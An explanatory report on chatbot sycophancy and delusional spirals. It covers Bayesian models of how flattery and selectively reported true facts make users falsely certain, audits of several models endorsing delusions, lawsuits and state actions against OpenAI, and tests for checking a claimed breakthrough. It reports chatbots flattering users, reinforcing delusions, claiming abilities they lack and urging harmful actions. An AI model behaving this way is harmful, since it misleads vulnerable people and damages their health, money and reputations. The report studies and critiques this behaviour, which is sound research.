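Augustin and colleagues present the framework as a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Researchers don't know whether people whose chatbots mirror them more closely are more likely to develop delusions, or whether the three features are worse together than separately. They could safely begin with something like the number game, switching mirroring, memory and praise on and off to see which raise confidence in a wrong answer.

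### When encouragement is useful

Encouragement can also be useful. A beginner who hears only about the faults in a first proof may give up before learning to write a good one. Batista and Griffiths note that in creative work, going along with the user's idea is often the right thing to do. For example, a novelist who wants help with a faster-than-light engine doesn't need to be told that relativity rules it out.

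People also don't like every kind of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports four studies using a questionnaire for rating chatbot replies. Excitement in the replies was associated with a good opinion of the chatbot, but obsequiousness, or fawning, was not. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how users complained that the GPT-4o update, since withdrawn, was too obsequious. Such complaints give companies a reason to reduce excessive praise.

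This only helps with flattery that people notice. Most students in Bo and colleagues' study did not notice it, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "honest". If a company removed the gushing praise but the chatbot still selected only favourable evidence, users might complain less but be misled just as badly.

A chatbot can be kind to Marta without misleading her. It could tell her that finding Fermat's method on her own was impressive, that the method is nearly 400 years old, and that she should try it on a number whose factors are far apart.

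## Could a perfectly rational user be misled?

A user who reasons perfectly can still become certain of something false if she is wrong about how a chatbot chooses what to tell her. This rarely happens if she understands how it chooses. Chandra and colleagues, at MIT and the University of Washington, studied both cases with a mathematical model published in February 2026. The experiments on real people lasted minutes, but researchers can run a simulated conversation for as long as they like and increase the flattery without harming anyone.

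### One question and two facts

The model reduces a conversation to one yes-or-no question. Chandra and colleagues use the example of whether vaccines are safe. The true answer is yes, and the user starts out giving it a 50% chance.

At the start of each round, the user voices an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, for example, there is a 70% chance that she says so. The bot then receives two new facts, such as headlines from that day's news. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true answer and otherwise points to the false one. The bot reports one fact, and the user updates her belief.

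In some rounds, the bot is impartial and accurately reports one of the two facts, picked at random. Otherwise it flatters, choosing whatever report would most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced. The probability that it flatters in a given round is called π.

Suppose she says she is worried about the flu shot, and the day has two headlines: a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and a child had a severe allergic reaction. A flattering bot that reports only true facts will mention the allergic reaction. One that can invent facts might instead claim that the study did find a link. Both bots support whatever view she expresses, so if she says in the next round that vaccines are safe, they will look for support for that instead.

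Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever a user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This threshold measures only how certain the user is. The simulated user gives unwelcome reports their full weight, so she never has a delusion in the psychiatric sense.

### How twelve reports produce certainty

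The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence. For a question with two answers, it is simplest to write it in odds:

new odds on the false answer = old odds × (probability of the report if the false answer is right ÷ probability of the report if the true answer is right)

Chandra and colleagues first consider a "naive" user, who assumes that the bot is always impartial. She thinks a report favouring the false answer has a probability of 3/5 if that answer is right and 2/5 if it isn't, so each such report multiplies her odds by 1.5. A report favouring the true answer divides them by 1.5. Only the difference between the two counts matters:

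odds on the false answer = 1.5^(reports for the false answer − reports for the true answer)

One report raises her confidence from 50% to 60%. A lead of five raises it to 88%, and a lead of 11 raises it to 98.9%, just short of the threshold. A lead of 12 makes the odds about 130 to 1, or 99.2%.

An impartial bot can also mislead her if, by chance, it reports enough facts favouring the false answer. But each fact it reports has only a 40% chance of doing so. Even in an endless conversation, the chance that these facts ever outnumber those favouring the true answer by 12 is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%.

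### Misleading someone with true facts

A flattering bot can mislead a user without saying anything false, because it can report whichever of the two facts suits the user. Each fact points to the true answer with probability 0.6, so both do with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In the other 64% of rounds, at least one fact points to the false answer, and the bot can report it.

While the user voices only the false view, the chance that a report supports it is therefore

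0.64π + 0.40(1 − π) = 0.40 + 0.24π

This exceeds one half when π is above about 0.42. Beyond that point, a bot that reports only true facts pushes her further from the truth on average. A bot that can invent facts always has a suitable report, so its threshold is lower, about 0.17.

An undecided user is safer than these thresholds suggest, because she voices each view equally often and the flattery cancels out. Even if the truthful bot flatters her every time, she must be about 71% sure of the false answer before most of its reports favour it. She becomes that sure once she has seen three more reports for the false answer than for the true one, which can easily happen by chance. After that, her own statements tend to prompt more reports that support the false answer.

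The same thing could happen to Marta if the chatbot just left out the test that failed. It could truthfully tell her that her program factored 10,403, that Fermat's idea led to important later methods, and that amateurs have made real discoveries in mathematics.

### Naive and warned users

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a "warned" user, who knows that the bot may flatter but not how often. She starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and she learns about both the question and the bot from each reply. With two kinds of user and two kinds of bot, there are four conditions.

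| User | Bot | Risk of false certainty as flattery increases |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Can invent facts | Rises from under 1% to 50% |
| Naive | Reports only true facts | Rises more slowly, to no more than about 15% |
| Warned | Can invent facts | Rises a little, then falls from about π = 0.6 |
| Warned | Reports only true facts | Rises a little, and is clearly above the impartial bot's from π = 0.2 |

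The 50% in the first row is for a bot that flatters in every round. Its reports contain no information about vaccines and only repeat the user's own opinions. Nearly every user becomes certain of something, and because users start undecided, half of them become certain of the wrong thing. About three-quarters end up with whichever view they voiced first.

The 15% in the second row follows from the model's settings and is the limit for an endless conversation, so the figure after 100 rounds is slightly lower. Preventing invented facts therefore helps naive users a lot but doesn't remove the danger.

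To separate the effect of flattery from that of inaccuracy, Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that invents facts at random, whatever the user has said. When all its reports are random, about 23% of naive users become certain of the false answer at some point because they treat noise as evidence, and more than twice as many do when the bot flatters them.

Warned users become falsely certain far less often. Chandra and colleagues plot their rates on a scale that runs to about 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users. If the bot can invent facts and nearly always flatters, the warned user notices that its reports follow her own statements and stops relying on them. Her confidence stays near 50% because she has learned little about vaccines. A bot that can invent facts is therefore most dangerous to her when it flatters only some of the time.

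Heavy flattery doesn't give the same protection when the bot reports only true facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective reporting is harder to detect than fabrication. Another likely reason is that selected facts are still informative, so a warned user is right to keep updating their beliefs on them, and anyone who does will occasionally be misled by chance.

### Rational, but wrong about the source

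The naive user applies Bayes' rule perfectly but never questions her assumption that the bot is impartial. If she keeps voicing the same view to an inventing bot that flatters every time, 12 reports in a row are certain to agree with her. With an impartial bot, the chance of that is at most 0.6^12, or about 1 in 460. A sensible person might start to suspect flattery, but the naive user can't because her model of the bot doesn't allow for it.

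Economists call someone like her a misspecified Bayesian because she updates her beliefs correctly but is wrong about where her evidence comes from. *Misspecified Bayesianism*, a working paper on the website of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, shows that she could end up believing almost anything if the question has a limited number of possible answers and she rules none of them out at the start. So it is unsurprising that a naive user can be misled. Chandra and colleagues' result is useful because it shows that even a little flattery (π = 0.1) measurably raises the risk.

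Batista and Griffiths, whose number game tested the effects of selected examples on real people, also give a mathematical argument. Their chatbot produces evidence as if the user's current guess were true, rather than picking the most flattering fact available, so some of the evidence goes against her. Under the vaccine model's settings, a user who says vaccines are dangerous would get a report supporting her 60% of the time. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief across many such users stays the same while each user grows more certain. A thousand undecided users would split into roughly 500 who were sure of the truth and 500 who were sure of the opposite. According to Batista and Griffiths, the rational user is misled because she wrongly assumes that the evidence is unselected.

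These results are still a good reason not to blame people who are misled. The naive user isn't lazy and doesn't want to be flattered. Her mistake is also common in practice, since most students who tried a flattering and a corrective chatbot noticed no difference between them. But Chandra and colleagues' claim that even an ideal reasoner is vulnerable depends mainly on the warned user, for whom the effect is small.

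### Why the warned user is rarely fooled

The warned user discounts the bot's agreement. Suppose she knows that a truthful bot flatters in every round, and she has just voiced the false view. A report supporting her view has a probability of 0.84 if she is right and 0.64 if she is wrong, so it multiplies her odds of being right by only 1.31. A report against her view means that both facts contradicted it, since the bot would otherwise have reported a supporting one. That divides her odds by 2.25, cancelling about three supporting reports. If the bot could invent facts, its agreement would give her no evidence.

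There is also a limit on how often a perfectly rational user can be fooled. Suppose 990 warned users ask about a true claim and another 990 ask about a false one. Their bots flatter as often as the users' starting assumptions imply, with every rate equally common. Anyone who becomes 99% sure of the claim must have received a series of replies at least 99 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. So for every user who is wrongly certain, there must on average be at least 99 who are rightly certain. Since only 990 users can be rightly certain, on average at most 10 of the other 990, or 1 in 99, can be wrongly certain.

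The limit holds however long they talk and however often they check their own confidence. This is an instance of Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017), which concerns medical trials, calls the same limit the "universal bound" and notes that it holds even if researchers look at the data after every observation. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) explains that the true figure is usually lower, because evidence arrives in steps that tend to overshoot the threshold. In the vaccine model, the confidence of a user who correctly believes her bot is impartial jumps from 98.9% to 99.2%, so her limit is about 1 in 130.

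For the warned user, the limit of 1 in 99 is an average over all the flattery rates she considers possible. The risk can be higher at one rate if it is lower at others. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) gives the same warning about a similar bound used in comparing versions of a website. Because the limit is an average, Chandra and colleagues can find risks slightly above 1% for some values of π. With 10,000 simulated conversations for each value, they can also detect differences of a few tenths of a percentage point, so a statistically significant effect can still be tiny.

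Real people who have been warned are probably less safe than the warned user in the model, who knows exactly how a flattering bot picks its reports and calculates how strong each one is as evidence. Someone who has read that chatbots can be sycophantic knows to discount what they say, but not by how much. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He recognised that his chatbot was flattering him, but it still manipulated him. He also increased his ketamine use on its advice, so the drug may have impaired more than his reasoning.

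### A small percentage of a billion people

Chandra and colleagues reply that small effects matter when so many people use chatbots. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people."

The arithmetic is right, but the model can't supply a real-world percentage, because Chandra and colleagues chose its settings to be plausible and didn't estimate them from real conversations. In the model, an impartial bot would also leave up to 0.8% of naive users wrongly certain, or nearly eight million people among a billion such users. The relevant number is how many more people flattery would mislead, which depends heavily on the settings and on how many real users resemble the naive one.

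The value of π for real chatbots is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50% to 70%, based on tests of several leading models. Batista and Griffiths cite the same tests, in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%. The threshold for a bot that invents facts is 17%, so 58.2% is far above it and 14.7% is just below. Neither figure exactly measures π, which is how often a chatbot picks evidence to please someone over a long conversation.

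Starting the user at 50% is reasonable for a question she has heard argued both ways, but most claims of a major discovery deserve a much lower starting probability. If Marta began by giving her factoring method one chance in 1,000, she would need 29 more favourable reports than unfavourable ones to reach 99%, instead of 12 more. She would also voice doubt in nearly every early round, and the model's bot would agree with her doubts.

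When Allan Brooks voiced doubts, ChatGPT kept reassuring him. The simulated bot supports whatever opinion the user has just voiced, so it might well have told him that he was right to worry. ChatGPT seems to have stuck to its earlier claims, which fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's own earlier messages had the strongest influence on its later ones. The simulation doesn't include this influence. It captures a feedback loop between user and bot, which the chat logs support, but it probably understates how hard it is for a doubtful user to get out.

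In another respect, the model makes the bot more informative than a real chatbot. Each round supplies two new facts, so even selected reports are separate pieces of evidence. When ChatGPT called Brooks's theory groundbreaking for the twelfth time, it was mostly repeating itself, so a rational user would have counted that praise at most once.

### Adding a source the chatbot doesn't control

The simulated user learns only from the bot and can't read a newspaper or ask a doctor. The simulation therefore fits someone who has stopped listening to anyone else, but it leaves out the obvious remedy of checking the bot's claims against other sources.

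Suppose the user also gets facts from a source that doesn't select them to suit her, such as a list of every vaccine study published that month. Each fact favours the truth 60% of the time, as before. Of every ten facts, about six will divide her odds on the false answer by 1.5 and four will multiply them by 1.5, a net gain of two facts for the truth. If the bot has already raised her belief in the false answer to 99.2%, she needs about 60 unselected facts on average to get back to 50%.

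That assumes she has stopped talking to the bot. If she keeps voicing the false view to a bot that always flatters her but states only true facts, the false answer gains a net of about 2.8 reports over ten rounds. She would need 14 outside facts for every ten replies to keep her belief in it from growing. If the bot could invent facts, she would need 50.

Stronger evidence works much faster. Suppose a factoring method that worked would fail on Marta's 617-digit number only one time in 1,000, perhaps because of a programming mistake, while her own method is practically certain to fail. One failure then divides her odds by 1,000, and her confidence drops from 99.2% to about 11%. A decisive test is valuable partly because nobody has to collect 60 weaker facts. But it helps only if Marta accepts what a failure would mean, and in the psychotic version of her story she would not.

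*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds outside information to a related model. Belief in this model moves continuously as the user's own judgement pulls it towards the middle and flattery pushes it towards the extremes. The strength of the push is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. Her judgement keeps the belief near the middle unless the push exceeds a critical strength, in which case the belief settles at one of two extremes and is hard to move. Reliable outside information can then bring her back to the truth if it is strong enough and she gives it enough weight.

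That result is encouraging, but it partly follows from how Ghosh and colleagues define reliable information, as information that pushes belief towards the truth. The information also reaches the user through the chatbot, which searches the internet and cites what it finds. If the chatbot picks true facts that match her opinion, the citations reinforce that opinion, and the more she trusts them, the more extreme her belief becomes. Genuine references are therefore not external validation when the chatbot chose them. Ghosh and colleagues suggest testing for this by starting several separate conversations while still undecided, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in others. A chatbot that finds evidence for both leanings may be sycophantic.

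A user with an outside source still has to decide which answers to check. Most people would check the surprising ones, but *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) shows how that habit can reward flattery. In its model, a check tends to expose a less reliable AI, because its answers are often further from the truth. If users rarely check answers they expect, such an AI does best by moving its answers towards what they already believe. Marta would probably check a reply saying that her method was 400 years old, because it would shock her. She has more to gain from checking the reply that says she has broken the world's encryption, but by the sixth week that no longer surprises her.

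## Have newer models, lawsuits and regulation reduced the problem?

In tests, newer versions of ChatGPT reinforce delusions much less often than GPT-4o did. Some other companies' chatbots still reinforce them about as often as GPT-4o did, or more often. The lawsuits are at an early stage. We can't tell whether delusional spirals have become rarer, because there is no reliable count of cases.

### Testing ChatGPT through its own website

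Researchers usually test a chatbot through its API, which lets software send messages to the model automatically. Ordinary users type into a website or app, where the company may add instructions and safety filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two.

The researchers started with 14 opening messages on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and home-made scientific theories. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. They tested each opening message on GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the API and the website, which gave 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. For the website conversations, research assistants copied each message by hand.

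Two assistants graded each reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They rated the strength of each behaviour from 1 to 3, and a model's score was its average total per reply.

On the website, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for bad behaviour. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo and later said it read "like a real internal leak". But GPT-5 scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o for good behaviour, so it encouraged the user less but contradicted them only slightly more. GPT-5 also still scored nearly 1 per reply for sycophancy. Kirgis and colleagues interpret this as flattery in almost every reply, though strong flattery in every third reply would give the same score.

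GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o's suggestions peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern seems safer, because a user who is still escalating after 15 turns needs help more than one who has just started.

Testing only through the API would have overstated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, making it look roughly sixfold when it was threefold on the website. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, whereas GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API.

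Results for the same model also changed within two months. In August 2025, an earlier project, Spiral-Bench, tested GPT-5 through the API and scored it about ten times as high for bad behaviour as for good. By early October the ratio had reversed, although the model's name in the API was the same.

### How realistic is a simulated user?

Kimi K2, which played the user, put similar pressure on both models, so comparing them is fairly informative. But Kirgis and colleagues did not base its behaviour on real users' conversations. In one test, the simulated user kept chatting as it said that it had rung a crisis line, was in an ambulance and had then arrived at the hospital, and GPT-5 went along with this.

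A simulated user also has no beliefs to change, so the audit can't show what these replies would do to a person. Its conversations were short, and twenty turns would cover only a small part of Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT. The researchers used temporary chats to keep the conversations separate, so they couldn't test the effect of memory across chats.

### Replaying conversations that went wrong

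In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real users' words instead. They took 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages each, from the chat logs of 18 people who said chatbots had harmed them. Most excerpts showed a chatbot doing something harmful, such as endorsing a delusion.

The researchers gave a newer model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. Each test used the original conversation, so the new replies never affected what the user said. GPT-5.1 judged the replies using codes from the earlier study of the logs. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour.

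| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Ascribed grand significance | Dismissed counter-evidence | Claimed abilities it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 85.4 | 81.8 | 22.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7 | 45.1 | 5.7 | 36.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 22.3 | 1.0 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 33.3 | 4.4 | 36.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 49.1 | 6.9 | 66.3 |

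These rates are far higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had shown the behaviour. This also makes the first row a poor baseline. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet it did much better when tested again. A model retested on the excerpts where it did worst will probably improve even if it hasn't changed. The original conversations may also have included memory or standing instructions that the test left out.

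The second row is a fairer baseline. GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o, and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed delusions about a third as often as GPT-4o. Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly better than GPT-4o, and Grok 4.20 did much worse.

Moore and colleagues advise against comparing companies because their models came out at different times. Release timing can't explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, though, since the tested versions are dated only four days apart. A bigger concern is that an OpenAI model judged all the replies and might have favoured other OpenAI models. OpenAI and Google also helped fund the work. Still, the judge's bias would have to be enormous to explain the gap between 62% and 1%.

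Some newer models endorsed delusions more often than older ones. GPT-4 Turbo, released before GPT-4o, did so in 18.5% of its replies, half GPT-4o's rate. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 61.9%, compared with 47.7% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4 still praised or encouraged the user in 62% of replies in the excerpts chosen for that behaviour, down from 89% for GPT-4o.

Having GPT-5.4 reason for longer before answering made no clear difference. Qwen3.5, a Chinese model whose intermediate reasoning is visible, shows how reasoning can fail. In one case, its reasoning text ruled out claiming to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but concluded that within the story the model was alive through the user's love.

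### Longer conversations

GPT-5.4 behaved worse when it was given more of the earlier conversation. Each extra 100 messages raised its rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for how often the earlier chatbot replies had shown such behaviour. With 350 extra messages, it failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of replies to suicidal users, up from 30.0%. So the short excerpts in the table probably make GPT-5.4 look safer than it would be after weeks of conversation.

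The good scores are also encouraging because the test partly measures whether a model can recover after endorsing a delusion, which Mehta and colleagues had recommended testing. It does this by presenting the original chatbot's replies as the tested model's own. GPT-5.4 usually recovered, though the test can't show whether the user would have listened.

It also doesn't measure whether a model can find the mistake in a false theory. A chatbot could avoid every behaviour in the table and still fail to recognise Marta's factoring method as Fermat's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which could score better or worse.

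### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back after users complained that the new model was cold. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Judging by the tests, this probably made conversations safer for people who switched to a newer ChatGPT model. People who switched to Grok 4.20 may have ended up with a less safe chatbot.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. It estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65–80% less common. OpenAI wrote the standards and measured the results itself, but the reversal in GPT-5's scores between August and October suggests some improvement.

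OpenAI also passes some sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering. Kirgis and colleagues note that outsiders can't test this system on a large scale, because it isn't available through the API. GPT-5.4's results suggest that extra reasoning doesn't help much by itself, so the benefit may depend on how OpenAI trained the models that take over.

There is less evidence about break reminders and parental controls. In Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI lists both among its safeguards but gives no figures for their effect. A reminder might help someone who has lost track of time, but Brooks would probably have dismissed it because he thought the world's banks were in danger.

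Memory controls may matter more, since memory can carry a false theory into a new chat. Neither Kirgis and colleagues nor Moore and colleagues tested these controls. Researchers could do so by running the same conversations with memory on and off.

### The lawsuits of November 2025

In November 2025, seven individuals or families sued OpenAI in California. Four of the suits concern people who died. Brooks and two other users, Jacob Irwin and Hannah Madden, brought the other three. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that ChatGPT was dangerous because it stored intimate details, imitated human empathy, flattered users, kept prompting them to continue and was available at any hour.

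Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing Brooks, lists his claims on its page *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. He says OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively and failed to warn him of the danger. He makes both claims under negligence, which requires carelessness, and under strict liability, which can make a manufacturer responsible for a defective product even if it was careful. He also claims OpenAI broke California's law against unfair business practices.

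On 3 February 2026, a judge grouped his case with 11 others so that one court could handle their common questions (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move. The court was still organising the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, when Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a steering committee and warned them to work together without "undue disagreement or delay" (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

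In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his 83-year-old mother, says that ChatGPT fed his delusions. Courthouse News reports that a judge allowed the case to continue in April 2026. The judge decided only that a similar case in state court was no reason to stop this one, not whether ChatGPT had contributed to the killing.

### What must Brooks prove?

Brooks first has to show that product liability law applies. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI, in its court filings, calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" and not a product. In an earlier case about a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida treated a Character.AI chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design, but that ruling doesn't bind a California court.

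AI companies may also rely on Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. The law fits chatbots less well because they write their own replies. Character.AI also argued that the constitutional right to free speech covered its chatbot's output, but the Florida court was not prepared to accept this at that stage.

Then Brooks has to prove causation. In California, a defect or careless act must have been a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. It doesn't have to be the only cause, so a plaintiff who was already vulnerable can still win. But if the same harm would have happened anyway, the defendant isn't responsible.

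Proving that a chatbot caused the harm could be difficult when the harm is an illness. OpenAI could argue that Irwin was already becoming manic, and that his sleeplessness and long conversations with ChatGPT were symptoms. His chat logs from before May might help show which came first.

Some of Brooks's claims don't depend on whether he was ill. He says his messages to experts and institutions damaged his reputation, and his transcript shows ChatGPT urging him to send them. The unfair business claim requires him to have lost money or property. Milton reports that ChatGPT told Brooks he needed a $275-a-year paid plan to apply his theory to cryptography.

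He must also connect the harm to a defect in ChatGPT, not just to ChatGPT. One way is to show that a safer design was possible. The tests of newer models may help him, since Kirgis and colleagues conclude that a company's choices affect how much its chatbot reinforces delusions. OpenAI could answer that it didn't know how to build GPT-5.4 in May 2025. But GPT-4 Turbo was more than a year old by then, and it endorsed delusions half as often as GPT-4o in the replayed conversations.

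### The attorneys general

In December 2025, 42 US states demanded that AI companies protect users from sycophancy and "delusional outputs". The demand was a warning and created no new law.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General also named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant and alleges he personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies.

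On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate but coordinated suits. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They say that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and violence, failed to discourage suicide and gave dangerous medical advice. They cite the chatbot's sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent.

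Texas sued nine days later, also under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued in November over what its attorney general called deceptive safety claims, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

States usually have less to prove in these cases than Brooks does. To prove that a company deceived consumers, they generally have to show that its claims were misleading, not that its product made a particular person ill. A state could therefore win without a court deciding whether chatbots cause delusions.

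In its reply to the eight states, OpenAI said that it had "built industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. It also asked for industry-wide rules, which is reasonable given Grok's scores. But age-specific protections do nothing for adults, and the people in the best-documented false breakthroughs were all adults.

### Laws about chatbots

Some states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to keep people company. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires their operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also give users they know to be children a break reminder at least every three hours. New York has a similar rule about suicidal thoughts and requires regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human.

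Both laws focus on suicide and self-harm. Marta knows she is talking to a machine and has no thoughts of suicide, so neither law would help her much. A rule aimed at false breakthroughs might forbid a chatbot from reporting tests it never ran. A court could check this by comparing the chatbot's claims with the company's records, without deciding whether the user was deluded.

### Has legal pressure changed the models?

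Kirgis and colleagues suggest that public criticism and lawsuits helped make GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. That is plausible, but the seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 can't explain the improvement, because the researchers had already found much better API scores for GPT-5 in October. Press reports, user complaints and an earlier lawsuit over a teenager's suicide are more likely influences.

The later suits may still matter because they could be expensive for OpenAI. Eight states sued the company after Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A settlement of that size would give OpenAI a strong reason to make ChatGPT safer. But it could also lead the company to concentrate on children and suicide, the most prominent issues in the complaints, and do less for an adult who thinks he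 has broken the internet's encryption.

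## Can a second chatbot check the first one's verdict?

A second chatbot can expose some false breakthroughs, but its praise is weak evidence that a claim is true. Allan Brooks took the same theory to Google's Gemini twice in May 2025. The first reply encouraged him, and the second ended his belief in the theory.

### One theory, two questions

Brooks first consulted Gemini about a week before the episode ended, when he was already watching for black vans. Milton reports that Brooks later realised his prompts had been leading. Gemini replied that if chronoarithmics was viable, he would be a modern-day Einstein, with a mind "almost unprecedented in human history", and ChatGPT agreed with this assessment.

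On 24 May he opened a new chat with Gemini and described a hypothetical case in which he had created a mathematical framework that let ChatGPT solve complex knapsack problems with historic efficiency. He asked for the odds that this was wrong. Gemini's reply put the chance of such a discovery being real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". It gave as a more likely explanation that the AI had misunderstood the problem and was mirroring its user's excitement.

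These replies are compatible, because the first is about how impressive the theory would be if it worked and the second is about how likely it was to work. Breaking the internet's encryption would take genius, which is one reason to doubt that somebody has done it in two weeks. Brooks took the first reply to mean that the theory was likely to work.

The new chat probably mattered too. For *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens*, Hill and Freedman gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash short excerpts from Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT and asked each for the next reply. At every point tested, both models answered much as ChatGPT had. One reply affirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat something. So Gemini had no special resistance to the story, and did better when it was given the whole story in one message.

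Brooks changed the question and the chat at the same time, so we can't tell which helped more. Gemini relied only on a description and hadn't found a mistake in his mathematics. It might well have given the same answer to a real discovery described in the same words. It was right mainly because claims like his are almost always false.

### A fixed test

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), posted on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, proposes a test for people in Brooks's position. The test is the first of three steps, and the later ones involve experiments and feedback from other people.

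| What to do | Why |
|---|---|
| Use a leading model that has never seen the idea, on a new account or with memory and personalisation off | Earlier praise can't get into the context |
| Decide how much weight the answer will get before reading it | Afterwards it is easy to find reasons to dismiss bad news |
| Attach a document with the main claims and evidence | The model judges the work, not a friendly conversation about it |
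| Copy a set prompt word for word | The user can't steer the model with leading questions |
| Don't present the work as one's own | Models tend to validate their users |

Given this prompt, the model must assess how valid and how new the work is, whether the mathematics is correct, and whether the project is science, art or something else. According to the prompt, some people do interesting research with chatbots while others are fooled into thinking they do, and the model must decide which is happening here. It must also give probabilities for several hypotheses and finish with an email to the author, which implies that the author is not the person submitting the prompt.

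Experiments support hiding the authorship. Sharma and colleagues found that models gave more positive feedback on writing when users said it was their own. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with a wrong opinion considerably more often when it began with "I believe" than with "They believe". *Check My Work?* (2025) tested five models and found they were much less likely to give the right answer when a student mentioned a wrong one. The attached document should therefore also leave out any earlier chatbot's verdict. A user could also try the method in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), which swaps the authorship labels and keeps the answers the same. If Marta's factoring method gets a better review when it is labelled as her own work than as a stranger's, the difference can't come from the mathematics.

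The post warns against showing the criticism to the first chatbot, which will probably explain it away. Brooks did this and still reached the right answer, but someone who stopped after ChatGPT's first rebuttal might have become more certain. Asking the new chatbot how to fix the problems it found is safer, though it may also start flattering the user once a long discussion has revealed what they want.

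It is unclear how well the test works. The post gives no error rates, and eggsyntax calls the prompt imperfect. One reader tried it on a "crank-flavored" essay about ageing. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised the essay lavishly, GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the reader's opinion. After trying more cases, eggsyntax planned to stop recommending Gemini, which had rescued Brooks, because it flattered too readily even with this prompt.

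### What a chatbot's praise is worth

The value of praise depends on how often a chatbot praises real discoveries and how often it praises false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 claimed breakthrough in 1,000 is real, and that a chatbot praises 95% of the real ones and 80% of the false ones. For 100,000 claims, that gives:

| | Real | False |
|---|---|---|
| Praised | 95 | 79,920 |
| Criticised | 5 | 19,980 |
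| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

Of the 80,015 praised claims, 95 are real, or about 0.12%, compared with 0.10% of claims before the chatbot answered. Its praise is therefore almost no evidence that a claim is real, even though the chatbot praises nearly every real discovery.

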